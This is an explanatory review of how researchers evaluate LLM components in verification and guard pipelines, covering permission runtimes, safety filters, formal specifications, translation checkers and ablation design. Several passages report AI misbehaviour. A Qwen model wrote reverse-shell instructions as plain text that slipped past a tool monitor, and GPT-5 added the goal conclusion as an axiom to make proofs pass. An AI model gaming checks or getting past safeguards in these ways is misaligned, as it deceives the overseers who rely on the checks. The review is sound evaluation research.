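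The main test ran 33 scripted tasks, including deliberate attempts to gain permissions in this way. All 33 passed, none of the 119 effects was unauthorized, and the runtime did not wrongly deny any of the 119 permitted attempts. When the same plans ran through a simple wrapper around the tools, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorized. When they ran through the full runtime without the protection that kept agents' data separate, two unauthorized effects got through. The suite can therefore detect a missing protection, at least among those it covers. A live LLM would be less suitable for this comparison because it might attempt a forbidden action with one version of the runtime and not with another.

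Zhang states that the scripted plans isolate "Runtime mediation rather than model judgment", and tests the model separately. One live LLM carried out four workflows three times each, and all 12 runs were safe and useful. In one workflow, which closely resembles the refund example, the agent had to issue a single partial refund through a customer portal, ignore a malicious instruction planted in the customer's text, and confirm the result.

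Twelve runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. An agent that failed one run in ten would pass all 12 about 28% of the time even if the runs were independent, and these runs covered only four workflows. The live tasks also differed from the scripted ones, so, unlike the comparison by Wang and colleagues, these results can't show whether the scripts overstated anything. Zhang reports the two sets of results separately and describes the live figures as observations of one model's behavior, not estimates of a general rate.

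A second live experiment compared two ways of presenting tools to the LLM, with 15 runs of each. All 30 runs reached the required end state, but only 13 of the 15 in each group (87%) were fully correct, meaning that the agent also took the right route and finished properly.

If the runtime's permission checks are sound, they don't depend on a strong LLM. An LLM can still be tricked into taking a harmful action that the rules allow, as Zhang acknowledges. The scripted tasks don't measure how often that would happen.

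### Testing a filter on captured outputs

Some pipelines use one LLM to check another's output, and variation in that output makes the checker hard to test. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, met this problem with AgentWarden, a system that limits which tools an agent can use. They asked a small Qwen model for a reverse shell, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. AgentWarden monitored for dangerous tool calls, but the model wrote the instructions as ordinary text, so nothing stopped them. Sidik and Rokach added a filter based on Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety-classification LLM, to check the agent's text.

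They argue that nobody can evaluate such a filter by rerunning live prompts. Given the same malicious prompt, the Qwen model produced dangerous instructions on some runs and refused on others. A refusal gives the filter nothing to catch, so the result of a live test would depend partly on chance. They therefore saved dangerous outputs and gave the filter the same texts each time. The filter flagged all four dangerous texts and none of three harmless ones.

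Captured outputs are a sensible way to get a component score for the filter, and they let a developer compare two filters on identical texts. They don't measure how often the agent's LLM produces dangerous text. If it does so for a share d of malicious requests, and the filter catches a share c of the results, then the share of requests that lead to dangerous text reaching the user is

d(1 − c)

With c at 90%, this rate is 0.5% for an LLM that complies with 5% of malicious requests and 5% for one that complies with half of them. The saved texts only provide an estimate of c, which may not carry over to another LLM, because its dangerous answers could look different. Live prompts can measure both c and the compliance rate if a tester runs them many times and people label every output. This takes more work than using saved texts, but it means the claim that live evaluation can't work goes too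 far.

The sample was also very small. A filter that caught only half of all dangerous texts would have a one in 16 chance of catching all four in the sample. One that wrongly flagged a third of harmless texts would have about a 30% chance of passing all three.

In later live use, the filter blocked instructions for another kind of remote shell, which the Qwen model wrote on the second of three attempts. But when Sidik and Rokach connected an agent that writes its tool calls as XML, a text format with labeled tags, the filter classified a tool call as violent crime. The saved texts had contained no XML. According to the paper's appendix, the developers then made the filter skip any message that contains the tool-call tags. This could also let through dangerous text in the same message as a tool call, so a test corpus for the new version would need to include such messages.

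AgentWarden also had a more serious failure after a test with a stand-in. One of its components learns which tools to offer the agent for each type of task. Its score is the number of tools the agent uses divided by the number it was offered, so offering unnecessary tools lowers the score. For training, Sidik and Rokach replaced the agent with a simulation that always used a fixed fraction of the available tools. The component scored a perfect 1.0 in this simulation. In production testing, both saved versions offered only a memory-search tool, whatever the task, so the agent couldn't write code or send an email.

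The failed component was a small learned policy, not an LLM, but the simulation stood in for the LLM agent's behavior. The simulation rewarded a short list of tools without showing whether an agent could do its work with those tools. AgentWarden now detects this failure and falls back on hand-written rules. Sidik and Rokach plan to retrain the component on real sessions.

### Gold goals and LLM-written goals

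A stand-in causes much less confusion when the researchers also report what happens without it. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, did this for EG-VAR, a system that answers questions about tables and attaches a machine-checked proof to each answer. To answer which crater in a table has the largest diameter, an LLM first states the goal in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A deterministic tool finds the largest diameter and the name in the same row. A rule that Ren calls a lift states that the "name" column identifies the crater. The LLM combines these facts into a proof, and Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it. If no proof passes, the system gives no answer.

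Ren first tested EG-VAR on 120 questions with goals prepared in advance. EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly, while its LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 114 correctly with the same tools but no formal goal or proof check. In the second test, the LLM had to write each goal itself, and the results show where answers were lost.

| Outcome when the LLM writes the goal | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
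| Different answer based on a defensible reading | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Error in the benchmark | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| LLM wrote the wrong goal | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| System abstained | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| System gave up | 4.2% | 0% |

Ren's main figures for the LLM are error rates of 3.3% for Sonnet and 1.7% for Opus, a larger Claude model. On this measure, the gap between gold goals and LLM-written goals is small, and the LLM component looks strong. It also performed well on 20 questions about tables that Ren had altered to contradict common knowledge, for example by giving Egypt a population of 12. With Sonnet writing the goals, EG-VAR followed the table on all 20 questions, compared with 16 for Sonnet with tools but no proof check.

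The number of correct answers fell by more than the error rate suggests. Sonnet went from 120 correct answers to 101, and it wrote a clearly wrong goal in only four of those 19 cases. In eight other cases the system gave no answer, which is usually safer than a wrong one. Even so, the full pipeline's 84% was below the 95% that the same LLM achieved with tools alone. With the gold goals, the pipeline had scored higher than the LLM with tools, partly because the gold goals settled how to read the question. When a question asked which "time" had the lowest earthquake magnitude, the gold goal specified the date, but without it the LLM gave the time of day.

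### What the theorem guarantees

Two theorems support EG-VAR's claim to eliminate unsupported answers. The first guarantees that the tool-based evidence behind every verified answer came from a real tool call, and that the proof otherwise relies only on Lean, EG-VAR's fixed definitions and the approved lifts. It applies when the proof file uses only permitted assumptions, which a separate script can check afterwards. The second guarantees that every step of the proof follows from those assumptions. Neither theorem depends on the quality of the LLM, so both would still hold if a much weaker model replaced Sonnet.

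The theorems do not guarantee that the formal goal means the same as the question, and they do not cover wrong lifts or some errors in the source data. The kernel accepted proofs for all four of Sonnet's wrong goals. One question asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, but the LLM left out "top five", so its goal averaged all such companies in the table. Another asked about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the LLM left out the country. The kernel correctly proved the answers to these altered questions, and the system marked them as verified.

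The theorems therefore cover the path from the table to the answer, but the path from the question to the goal depends on the LLM. A perfect score with gold goals is evidence only about the first path. Comparing the goal with the LLM's own notes might catch some wrong goals. In the Congo case, the LLM had noted that it would filter by country but did not.

### How firm the small gap is

The 3.3% error rate depends on how Ren distinguished errors from defensible readings. An answer could count as defensible if the LLM had recorded its interpretation, but Ren classed the answer about the top five companies as an error even though the LLM had recorded its choice there too. If all five defensible readings counted as errors, the rate would rise to 7.5% for Sonnet and 5.8% for Opus. These five cases are hard to dismiss entirely because Ren selected the 120 questions on the basis that they were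 supposed to be unambiguous.

Ren tested Opus on only nine of the 120 questions, those on which Sonnet had written a wrong goal or the system had given up. The table's percentages for Opus assume that it would have matched Sonnet's outcomes on the other 111, where it might have made new mistakes. The reruns do show that a stronger LLM can fix some failures, because the system answered four of the nine questions correctly and the number of wrong goals fell from four to two.

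A Claude Sonnet model wrote the gold goals, a GPT-5.4 model reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were valid. Ren looked at the overall results of this process but did not edit any individual goal. Sonnet also took the later test, so its test goals and the gold goals may reflect the same misunderstandings. The comparison of final answers would catch some of these, but a wrong goal can produce the right answer by coincidence.

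Ren kept the lifts fixed in both tests, so even the second test used prepared inputs. The same LLM-based process had written these lifts, and a single table of country populations needed 63 of them. If one lift named the wrong column as the country, the kernel would accept wrong answers to every question that relied on that lift.

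## Direct tests of the LLM's translations and specifications

Ren's 3.3% error rate for LLM-written goals came from tracing wrong answers to their causes. A more direct test is to give the LLM a policy sentence and score the formal rule it writes, regardless of what the rest of the pipeline does with that rule. The hard part is deciding whether the rule is correct. Researchers use different criteria for this, which is partly why published error rates for LLM translations vary widely.

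### Ways to score a rule

The easiest test to run is a syntax check, which shows only that a machine can read the rule. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that code obeys the rule, can accept bad code if the rule is wrong, so its acceptance is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the refund shop's payment code has a bug and pays any refund up to $5,000 without approval. If the LLM also writes $5,000 in the rule instead of $500, the verifier will prove that the code obeys the rule.

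A vacuity test checks for rules that have no effect, such as a ban on refunds that are both above and below $500. Test cases check whether the rule gives the right verdicts on chosen requests. The strictest test is logical equivalence, in which a solver searches for any request on which the LLM's rule and a correct reference rule disagree. If the solver proves that none exists, the two rules mean the same thing. This constructed table applies the tests to three versions of the refund rule.

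| Test | Limit of $500 (correct) | Limit of $5,000 | Rule that never applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proof that the faulty payment code obeys the rule | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Vacuity test | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Test case: allow a $100 refund | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Test case: refuse an unapproved $750 refund | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Equivalence to a correct reference | Pass | Fail | Fail |

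Only the correct rule fails the proof, because the code really is faulty.

Testing equivalence requires a correct reference rule. Without one, a tester can ask a person or an LLM to compare the LLM's rule with the policy sentence. The tester can also use round-trip translation, in which an LLM translates the rule back into English and the tester compares the result with the original sentence.

### What a verifier's acceptance is worth

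*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these tests to the same set of LLM-written specifications. A specification is a formal statement of what a program should do. Here, each specification was a contract, which lists the inputs a function accepts and what it guarantees about the output. Five LLMs in four workflows wrote contracts and proofs for 762 small Rust programs, producing 13,716 files. The verifier, Verus, accepted about half of the files.

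Of the 7,081 accepted files that the researchers could score, only 42.3% also passed a vacuity test, a set of test cases and a comparison with a reference contract. At least one of these tests flagged 53.5%, and the rest had incomplete results. One contract was for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so an invented list of that length would have satisfied it.

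Many of the flags counted in the 53.5% mean only that Verus failed to prove two contracts equivalent, so that figure is not an error rate. In 44.7% of the flagged files, the tests found either a concrete counterexample or a proof that the contract was vacuous. About 24% of accepted contracts therefore have a demonstrated fault, and the true share of faulty contracts probably lies between 24% and 54%. Some of the faults may be in the reference contracts rather than the LLM's. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious reference contracts and judged 36 of them likely to be defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 LLM contracts that had failed against it proved equivalent to the repaired version.

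Acceptance rates were also a poor way to compare LLMs. In one workflow, DeepSeek-Reasoner got 24 percentage points more files accepted than Llama 4 Maverick, but DeepSeek-Reasoner's contracts were not clearly more correct. Vacuous contracts can even raise the acceptance rate. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus workflow had a higher acceptance rate than StarVerus (77.0% to 73.4%), but about 13% of its contracts guaranteed nothing about the output, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. Such contracts were rare overall, at about 1.5% of accepted files.

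Test cases are a useful but incomplete substitute for a proof of equivalence. Of the accepted contracts that passed every available test case, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference. To find out what the test cases missed, Wang, Jiang and colleagues made 943 known alterations to correct contracts. The test cases caught 391 of 394 contracts that wrongly excluded valid inputs, but only 46 of 62 that admitted invalid ones and 334 of 415 that guaranteed too little. A refund shop could expect the same imbalance, because almost any ordinary request exposes a rule that blocks too much, while exposing a rule that allows too much takes a request that it wrongly allows.

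Strict tests can also mislead, because a proof may fail when the specification is correct but the prover is too weak. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs to write specifications for 164 programming problems in Rocq, a proof language. A specification passed if an LLM prover could prove that it accepted every correct test case and could not prove that it accepted any incorrect one. Pass rates ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But when they tested specifications written by experts, even the best LLM prover could prove all the correct cases for only 50 of the 164 (30.5%). The low pass rates are therefore weak evidence that the LLM-written specifications were wrong.

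### When the program is wrong

Most of these studies pair each specification with a correct program. In practice, verification is for programs that might be wrong, so a good specification should sometimes make the proof fail. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro the task description and the program without revealing whether the program was correct. All three models ran with reasoning modes off.

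On the incorrect programs, the proof failed for 83% to 95% of the specifications with valid syntax. A proof should fail when the program is incorrect, but it can also fail because the specification itself is wrong. The researchers therefore ran each specification on up to 40 test cases to see whether it rejected wrong outputs and accepted right ones. By this measure, each model produced a valid and faithful specification for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs (24.3% to 26.0%).

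That figure could be too low, especially for GPT-5.5, which wrote complicated specifications that the method often couldn't classify. If all 303 of its unclassified specifications were faithful, its rate would be about 60%. The automatic labels also agreed only moderately with human labels.

The most dangerous outcome was a specification that let an incorrect program pass. This happened for 33 of the 903 incorrect programs with GPT-5.5, 69 with DeepSeek and 83 with GPT-5.4-mini. Some of these specifications were too weak to expose the bug, but for each model, more than half described the program's faulty behavior as the requirement. At the refund shop, an LLM given the faulty payment code might likewise write a $5,000 limit into the specification because the code enforces that limit.

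Hiding the code would prevent this kind of copying, but it makes proofs harder. On correct programs, the proof succeeded for 22.7% of specifications when the LLM was given only the code, 18.5% when it was given the code and the task description, and 9.3% when it was given the description with just the function's name and inputs. Part of the advantage of including the code comes from copying. In one example, the task defined a number step by step and the program used a shortcut formula. When GPT-5.5 was given both, its specification followed the task's definition, and the solver couldn't complete the proof. When it was given only the code, it copied the formula and the proof succeeded immediately. A simple rule about refund requests avoids much of this trade-off, because the checker compares values without having to prove anything about loops or memory.

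Verifier feedback also has mixed effects. In one workflow, the LLM first worked out the requirement, then revised its specification after failed proofs. This workflow raised the share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs from 25.0% to 29.5%. However, GPT-5.5 had slightly fewer faithful specifications after the revisions (251) than before them (256). Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a failed proof can lead the LLM to change a faithful specification to fit the incorrect program.

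### Translating the rule back

A judge that reads the requirement first may expect the formal rule to match it and overlook a mistake. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two LLMs to try to avoid this. The first describes the formal rule in English without seeing the requirement. The second compares that description with the requirement without seeing the formal rule. In one example, a contract was supposed to describe removing the first element of a list. The first LLM described a list without its last element, and the second noticed the discrepancy.

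The method was tested on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. Some statements were faithful and others contained a planted error. About a third of the pairs contained a harmless rewrite, so a judge could not score well by rejecting anything that looked edited. The measure was macro recall, the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of faulty ones caught.

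| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LLM compares requirement and statement | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Blind back-translation | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Most of the gain over the list-assisted judge came from accepting more faithful statements. On Lean, the share of faulty statements caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, which would make back-translation the worse choice for a pipeline where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. The advantage also depended on the judge. When the judge could see the formal statement as well, back-translation added up to 27 points with the weakest model and almost nothing with the strongest. These scores don't measure how often an LLM makes such errors. Verification does little to catch them, since all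 182 faulty Dafny pairs passed it.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks an LLM's translations into logic without using an LLM. Its program uses a large hand-built grammar of English to work out the possible meanings of a sentence, converts each into logic, and has a solver test whether the LLM's formula is equivalent to any of them. Ordinary sentences are often ambiguous. For example, "A manager must approve every large refund" could mean that one particular manager approves them all or that any manager can approve each one. A test with a single reference formula would mark the other reading wrong. If the program can't complete its analysis, it abstains.

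FOL-Proof correctly classified all 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of which contained a planted error. The best LLM judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the faulty ones. A round trip that turned each formula into English and then back into logic accepted only 0.9% of the correct formulas. This is consistent with the better results for claimcheck, because Clark and Katz used models with about seven billion parameters or fewer, and their round trip required a second translation into logic, which added another chance for error.

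The same small models did poorly on the long sentences: only 23.1% of their 3,000 translations were correct, and 43% weren't valid formulas. On three simpler benchmarks, they got 66% to 74% right. When an LLM was given up to three more attempts at 500 rejected translations, it corrected 4.8% if told only to try again and 22.8% if given a diagnosis.

A good checker can still make a weak translator safe to use, though it may leave many questions unanswered. Clark and Katz passed translated problems to a deterministic reasoner only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence. Every answer the reasoner gave on the three simpler benchmarks was correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions. On the first benchmark, ProofWriter, using the first translation that ran instead gave correct answers to 76.5% of all questions, but only 85.2% of the answers it gave were correct.

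These benchmarks use simple, controlled English. Each new domain also needs a set of interpretation rules, which Clark and Katz built with an LLM's help. A certificate guarantees only that the grammar permits a reading, which may not be the one the writer meant. In a few cases, FOL-Proof accepted "none of these are" as a reading of "some of these are not".

### Where two often-quoted ranges come from

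The range of 24.8% to 34.2% that Dantas and colleagues cite for planning languages comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower figure is for GPT-4o without special training, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, after training on the task. The LLMs turned descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into problems that a planning program could solve. *Planetarium* tests each translation by converting it and its reference into graphs of objects and facts and checking whether the graphs match.

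GPT-4o's result shows how a pipeline score can mislead. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, and a developer who counted successful plans would have reported that figure. But only 24.8% of the translations described the right problem, so most of the plans solved a different one.

The 24.8% is a poor estimate for current LLMs, though. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many of its errors came from declaring types for objects, as many published planning examples do, even though the supplied puzzle definitions had no types. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers ignored that mistake. A strict planner might reject a file that contains it, but the LLM had not necessarily misunderstood the puzzle.

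The other range, 44.4% to 86.11% for temporal logic, appears to come from *nl2spec* (2023). Temporal logic expresses conditions about order and time, such as "no refund until a manager has approved it". The tool uses an LLM to break a sentence into fragments and translate each one, and a user can then add, edit or delete these partial translations. If the higher figure includes these corrections, it measures a person and an LLM working together and shouldn't be compared directly with results for an LLM working alone.

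Newer results are much higher. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several LLM generators translate the same sentence and uses differences in meaning between their formulas to guide revisions. It reached 96.4% and 100% on two strict test sets. The researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent, so the cleaner tests may explain part of the improvement over older scores. They also tried the system on driving laws, where the main obstacle was the vocabulary of basic facts used to build formulas. The refund shop has a similar difficulty when its policy mentions refunds but its tool list also contains store credit.

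### Whether LLMs rig the translation

An LLM that writes both a translation and a proof could cheat by choosing a translation that makes the proof easy. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) checked whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this. In each of 303 problems, the model had to determine whether a conclusion followed from premises given in English. It had to write the premises as axioms in Lean, state the conclusion as a theorem, and prove or disprove it. The simplest way to cheat would be to add the conclusion as an axiom.

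In some runs, the researchers told the model which answer to prove, asking it to prove each conclusion true in one run and false in another. If a model proved both, either its translations were inconsistent or the problem was faulty. They also tried a prompt hinting that a literal translation might not be enough. Between 87% and 99% of the Lean files compiled, and the researchers found no systematic cheating when a model did the whole job in one pass. It usually reported failure when it couldn't prove the requested answer. When it was free to choose its answer, 94% to 98% of its definite answers were correct. An LLM judge examined 124 wrong answers from across all the single-pass conditions and found that 95 rested on faithful translations, so translation was not the main source of error and the LLM component looks strong in this test.

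The results were worse when the researchers separated translation from proof. They told GPT-5 to keep its earlier translation fixed while it wrote the proof, but it added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of the cases analyzed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. A simple text comparison catches this kind of change, so a pipeline can use code to keep a rule fixed instead of asking an LLM not to change it.

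DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the locked translation. Its errors occurred earlier, when it translated the premises, and no later comparison could reveal them. In one single-pass run, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the LLM judge missed the error. The finding of no systematic cheating therefore depends partly on tests that can't detect every bad translation.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

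Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that combines several of these techniques. It translates a policy document into logic, and people can then inspect and correct the translation. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three LLMs separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions. A solver compares their translations, and by default the service continues only if all three agree. The service then tests whether the policy implies the conclusions.

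This design is appealing because a solver can find cases that an LLM overlooks. In one example, a park's chatbot told a senior visitor that $35.40 was not enough for a ticket. Two Claude models judged that answer correct, but the solver found that the visitor could buy discounted credits and pay about $35.34.

Amazon has advertised accuracy of "up to 99%" for the service. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) claims more than 99% "soundness", which is a different measure from accuracy. A later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) defines soundness as one minus the fraction of all decisions that were wrong approvals. A guard can therefore get a high score by approving very little. The table shows the later version's results on 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 were valid, plus a constructed guard that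 rejects everything.

| Guard | Valid statements approved | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| Constructed guard that rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |

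Amazon's default setting approved only 14.9% of the valid statements. Of its approvals, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% for Sonnet with extended thinking. Requiring agreement between translations cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also nearly halved correct approvals. This could be a reasonable choice for a company that faces large penalties for wrong answers and can send unapproved ones to staff. But a customer can't tell from the "99%" figure how many good answers the service will fail to approve.

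These are Amazon's own measurements, and they score the final verdict, so they don't isolate the LLM's translations. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the product's separate tests for the rules and the translations. In the rules test, a solver generates scenarios from the rules and a person reviews them. If a scenario allows an unapproved $750 refund, the shop knows that its formal policy is wrong, because no LLM had to translate the scenario. In the translation test, a user enters a question, an answer and the expected verdict, and the LLMs translate the question and answer as they would in normal use. A failure in this test could come from either the rules or the translation, so it makes sense to check the rules first.

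The service also produces a fidelity report, which scores how fully and accurately the formal policy represents the document and links each rule to its source sentence. Even a faithful policy covers only the facts it has variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may label the claim valid. The service returns findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software must handle them.

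### Asking for help when unsure

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to bound the translation error rate in advance. The system translates robot instructions into temporal logic one piece at a time. For "pick up the red box and place it in storage", it chooses the basic facts, such as whether the robot is holding the box, and the operators that order them.

At each step, an LLM answers the same question several times, and the system uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence. The system then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide which answers to keep. It chooses a cutoff from calibration examples with known correct translations, so that the kept set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. If only one answer remains, the system uses it. If several remain, a second LLM produces its own set and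 the system keeps the answers that appear in both. If that still leaves more than one, the user chooses. The system stops without a translation if it has no candidates left or the user sees that none is correct.

For a chosen error rate α, the guarantee is

P(formula means the same as the instruction) ≥ 1 − α

In one set of experiments, the system translated 99% of instructions correctly with a user intervention rate of 0.378%. The second LLM did much to keep that rate low. In one comparison, it cut the share of formulas needing any user help from 36.5% to 4%.

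The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new instructions are independent draws from the same distribution. The method also relies on the user to recognize the correct answer when asked. The probability is an average over instructions, so unusual ones can fail more often as long as common ones fail less. Sundarsingh and colleagues report strong results even when new instructions differed from the calibration examples, but the guarantee did not apply in those cases.

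If each of the refund policy's ten sentences has at most a 1% chance of a wrong translation, the chance of any error in the policy is at most 10%, even if errors are correlated. To get this per-sentence bound, the shop would need calibration sentences that resemble its own policy, each with a correct formal rule, and people would have to write or check those rules by hand.

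## Experiments that remove or swap the LLM

Scoring an LLM's translations shows how often they are correct, but not how much the pipeline relies on the LLM. An ablation that removes or replaces the LLM tests that reliance, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the LLM and which cases the tester counts.

### What to put in the LLM's place

In the earlier test, the rules blocked 900 of 1,000 unsafe requests, and the judging LLM blocked 30 of the other 100. Suppose the refund shop adds 1,000 legitimate requests. The rules allow 900 of them, and the LLM refuses 10 of the other 100. This table uses these hypothetical numbers to compare the full pipeline with several alternatives.

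| Version | Unsafe requests blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and LLM | 930 | 10 |
| Rules alone, allowing whatever they don't cover | 900 | 0 |
| Rules alone, refusing whatever they don't cover | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rules and a coin flip | 950 | 50 |
| Rules and random refusals at the LLM's rate (20%) | 920 | 20 |
| LLM alone | 800 | 100 |

"Rules alone" has two versions because the pipeline needs a default for requests that no rule covers. With "allow" as the default, removing the LLM seems to result in 30 fewer blocked attacks. With "refuse" as the default, removing it seems to result in 70 more blocked attacks but also 90 more refused customers. Neither comparison shows whether the LLM can distinguish unsafe requests from legitimate ones.

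A random replacement does show this, provided it refuses as often as the LLM. The coin flip blocks more attacks than the LLM only because it refuses half of the leftover requests, while the LLM refuses a fifth. At the LLM's rate, random refusals would block 20 attacks and turn away 20 customers. The LLM's judgment therefore accounts for only ten of the 30 attacks it blocks, and it prevents ten wrongful refusals of customers.

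The LLM-alone version measures what the rules add but, as the earlier example showed, says little about how the LLM handles leftover requests.

A random replacement is also useful when the LLM proposes candidates for a checker. If the tester only removes the LLM, the checker has nothing to check, and the LLM gets credit for any improvement that arbitrary candidates would have brought. The random proposer should have the same checker and number of attempts as the LLM. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a careful version of this test, although it replaced a guided search, not an LLM. The random version kept every constraint on which programs were allowed and lost only the guidance. With guidance, 45% of programs exceeded 70% accuracy, compared with 2% of the random ones. If the random version had also lost the constraints, the measured effect of the guidance would have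 included the effect of the constraints.

Random output is a poor baseline for a translator, because almost any random rule would be wrong. The shop could instead compare its translating LLM with a short program that uses a template to turn sentences of the form "no refund above this amount" into rules.

Swapping in a different LLM tests how much the choice of model matters. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared removal and replacement in systems where several LLM agents work together. Removing an agent reduced the success rate in 91% of measured cases. Replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, usually changed little, and 46% of the measured effects were positive. A developer could conclude from the removals that an agent's job is essential, but not that the job needs that particular model.

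### One pipeline, several denominators

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to separate the LLM's contribution from that of the symbolic component. Its pipeline, VerIbmc, proves that programs containing loops behave correctly. A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts, remains true after every pass, and implies the desired result when the loop ends.

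In one VerIbmc example, x starts at 1 and y can have any value. While x is at most 10, the program sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The task is to prove that y ends up below 10. VerIbmc first runs a verifier called ESBMC on the unmodified program. If the result is inconclusive, a symbolic search compares variables with each other and with constants, which gives at most 60 candidate statements here. The search finds that x is always at least 1, but this isn't enough for the proof.

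VerIbmc then asks an LLM for an invariant. In the example, the LLM proposes that y = 0 and that either x = 1 or x + y = 11. The verifier rejects y = 0, because y can start at any value, but proves the rest. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so y is at most 0 and the proof is complete. ESBMC checks every proposal, so a weak LLM leaves more programs unproved but can't get a false invariant accepted.

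Pirzada and colleagues tested five open LLMs, each with four strategies, on 499 problems.

| How the problems were solved | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone, without an invariant search | 114 | 22.8% |
| Symbolic search | 75 | 15.0% |
| With at least one invariant from an LLM | 248 | 49.7% |
| Not solved by any model and strategy | 62 | 12.4% |

The headline results count all 499 problems. The paper also gives results for the 323 problems that the verifier couldn't settle alone but that some configuration solved. Symbolic search solves 75 of these, so subtracting 75 leaves the problems for which the LLM was needed. In one of the table's three configurations, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, used tree-of-thoughts prompting, which tries four styles of reasoning and continues with the two that produce the best results.

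| Problems counted | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 499 | 431 (86.4%) | 342 (68.5%) | 285 (57.1%) |
| 323 harder problems | 314 (97.2%) | 229 (70.9%) | 172 (53.3%) |
| 248 that needed an LLM | 239 (96.4%) | 154 (62.1%) | 97 (39.1%) |

The headline understates the strongest LLM by ten points and overstates the weakest configuration by 18. Of the 499 problems, 189 are solved before any LLM call, which helps a weak LLM most, and 62 count as failures for every LLM. If q is the share of the 248 problems that an LLM solves, the headline is

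(189 + 248q) / 499

This is the earlier coverage formula with an extra group of cases that always fail. The headline figure must lie between 37.9% and 87.6%. It equals q at about 75%, so it overstates LLMs below that level and understates those above it. It also shrinks the differences between LLMs. GPT-OSS-120B leads Llama by 18 points on all 499 problems, but by 34 on the 248.

The subtraction is off by no more than four, judging by a table in the paper that counts 236, 150 and 93 problems solved with at least one LLM call. The phase table lists only 228 LLM solves for GPT-OSS-120B and 144 for Llama because it leaves out proofs that hold only if integers can grow without limit, which the other table includes. The phase table also has no row for tree of thoughts. The figures 431 and 314 are slightly inconsistent, because 431 is GPT-OSS-120B's best of three runs, while 314 matches a run that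 solved 428.

A more serious flaw is how the 248 problems were selected. The set includes only problems that at least one of the 20 configurations solved, so GPT-OSS-120B's own successes helped define the test on which it scores 96%. If a new model solved 40 of the 62 remaining problems, the set would grow to 288 and GPT-OSS-120B's score would drop to 83% without any change in its own performance. This is realistic, because pairs of LLMs in a supplementary experiment solved two problems that no single-LLM configuration had solved.

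A tester can avoid this by fixing the denominator before running any LLM. In VerIbmc, the symbolic component leaves 310 problems unsolved. GPT-OSS-120B solves 77% of these, Llama 50%, and Llama with tree of thoughts 31%. These figures may be too low, since some of the 62 may be impossible to solve within the ten-minute limit. The range from 77% to 96% therefore describes GPT-OSS-120B more accurately than either number alone.

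Even these figures include many retries, which help a weak proposer. On the first LLM call, GPT-OSS-120B solved about 196 of the 248 problems (79%), and Llama solved about 39 (16%).

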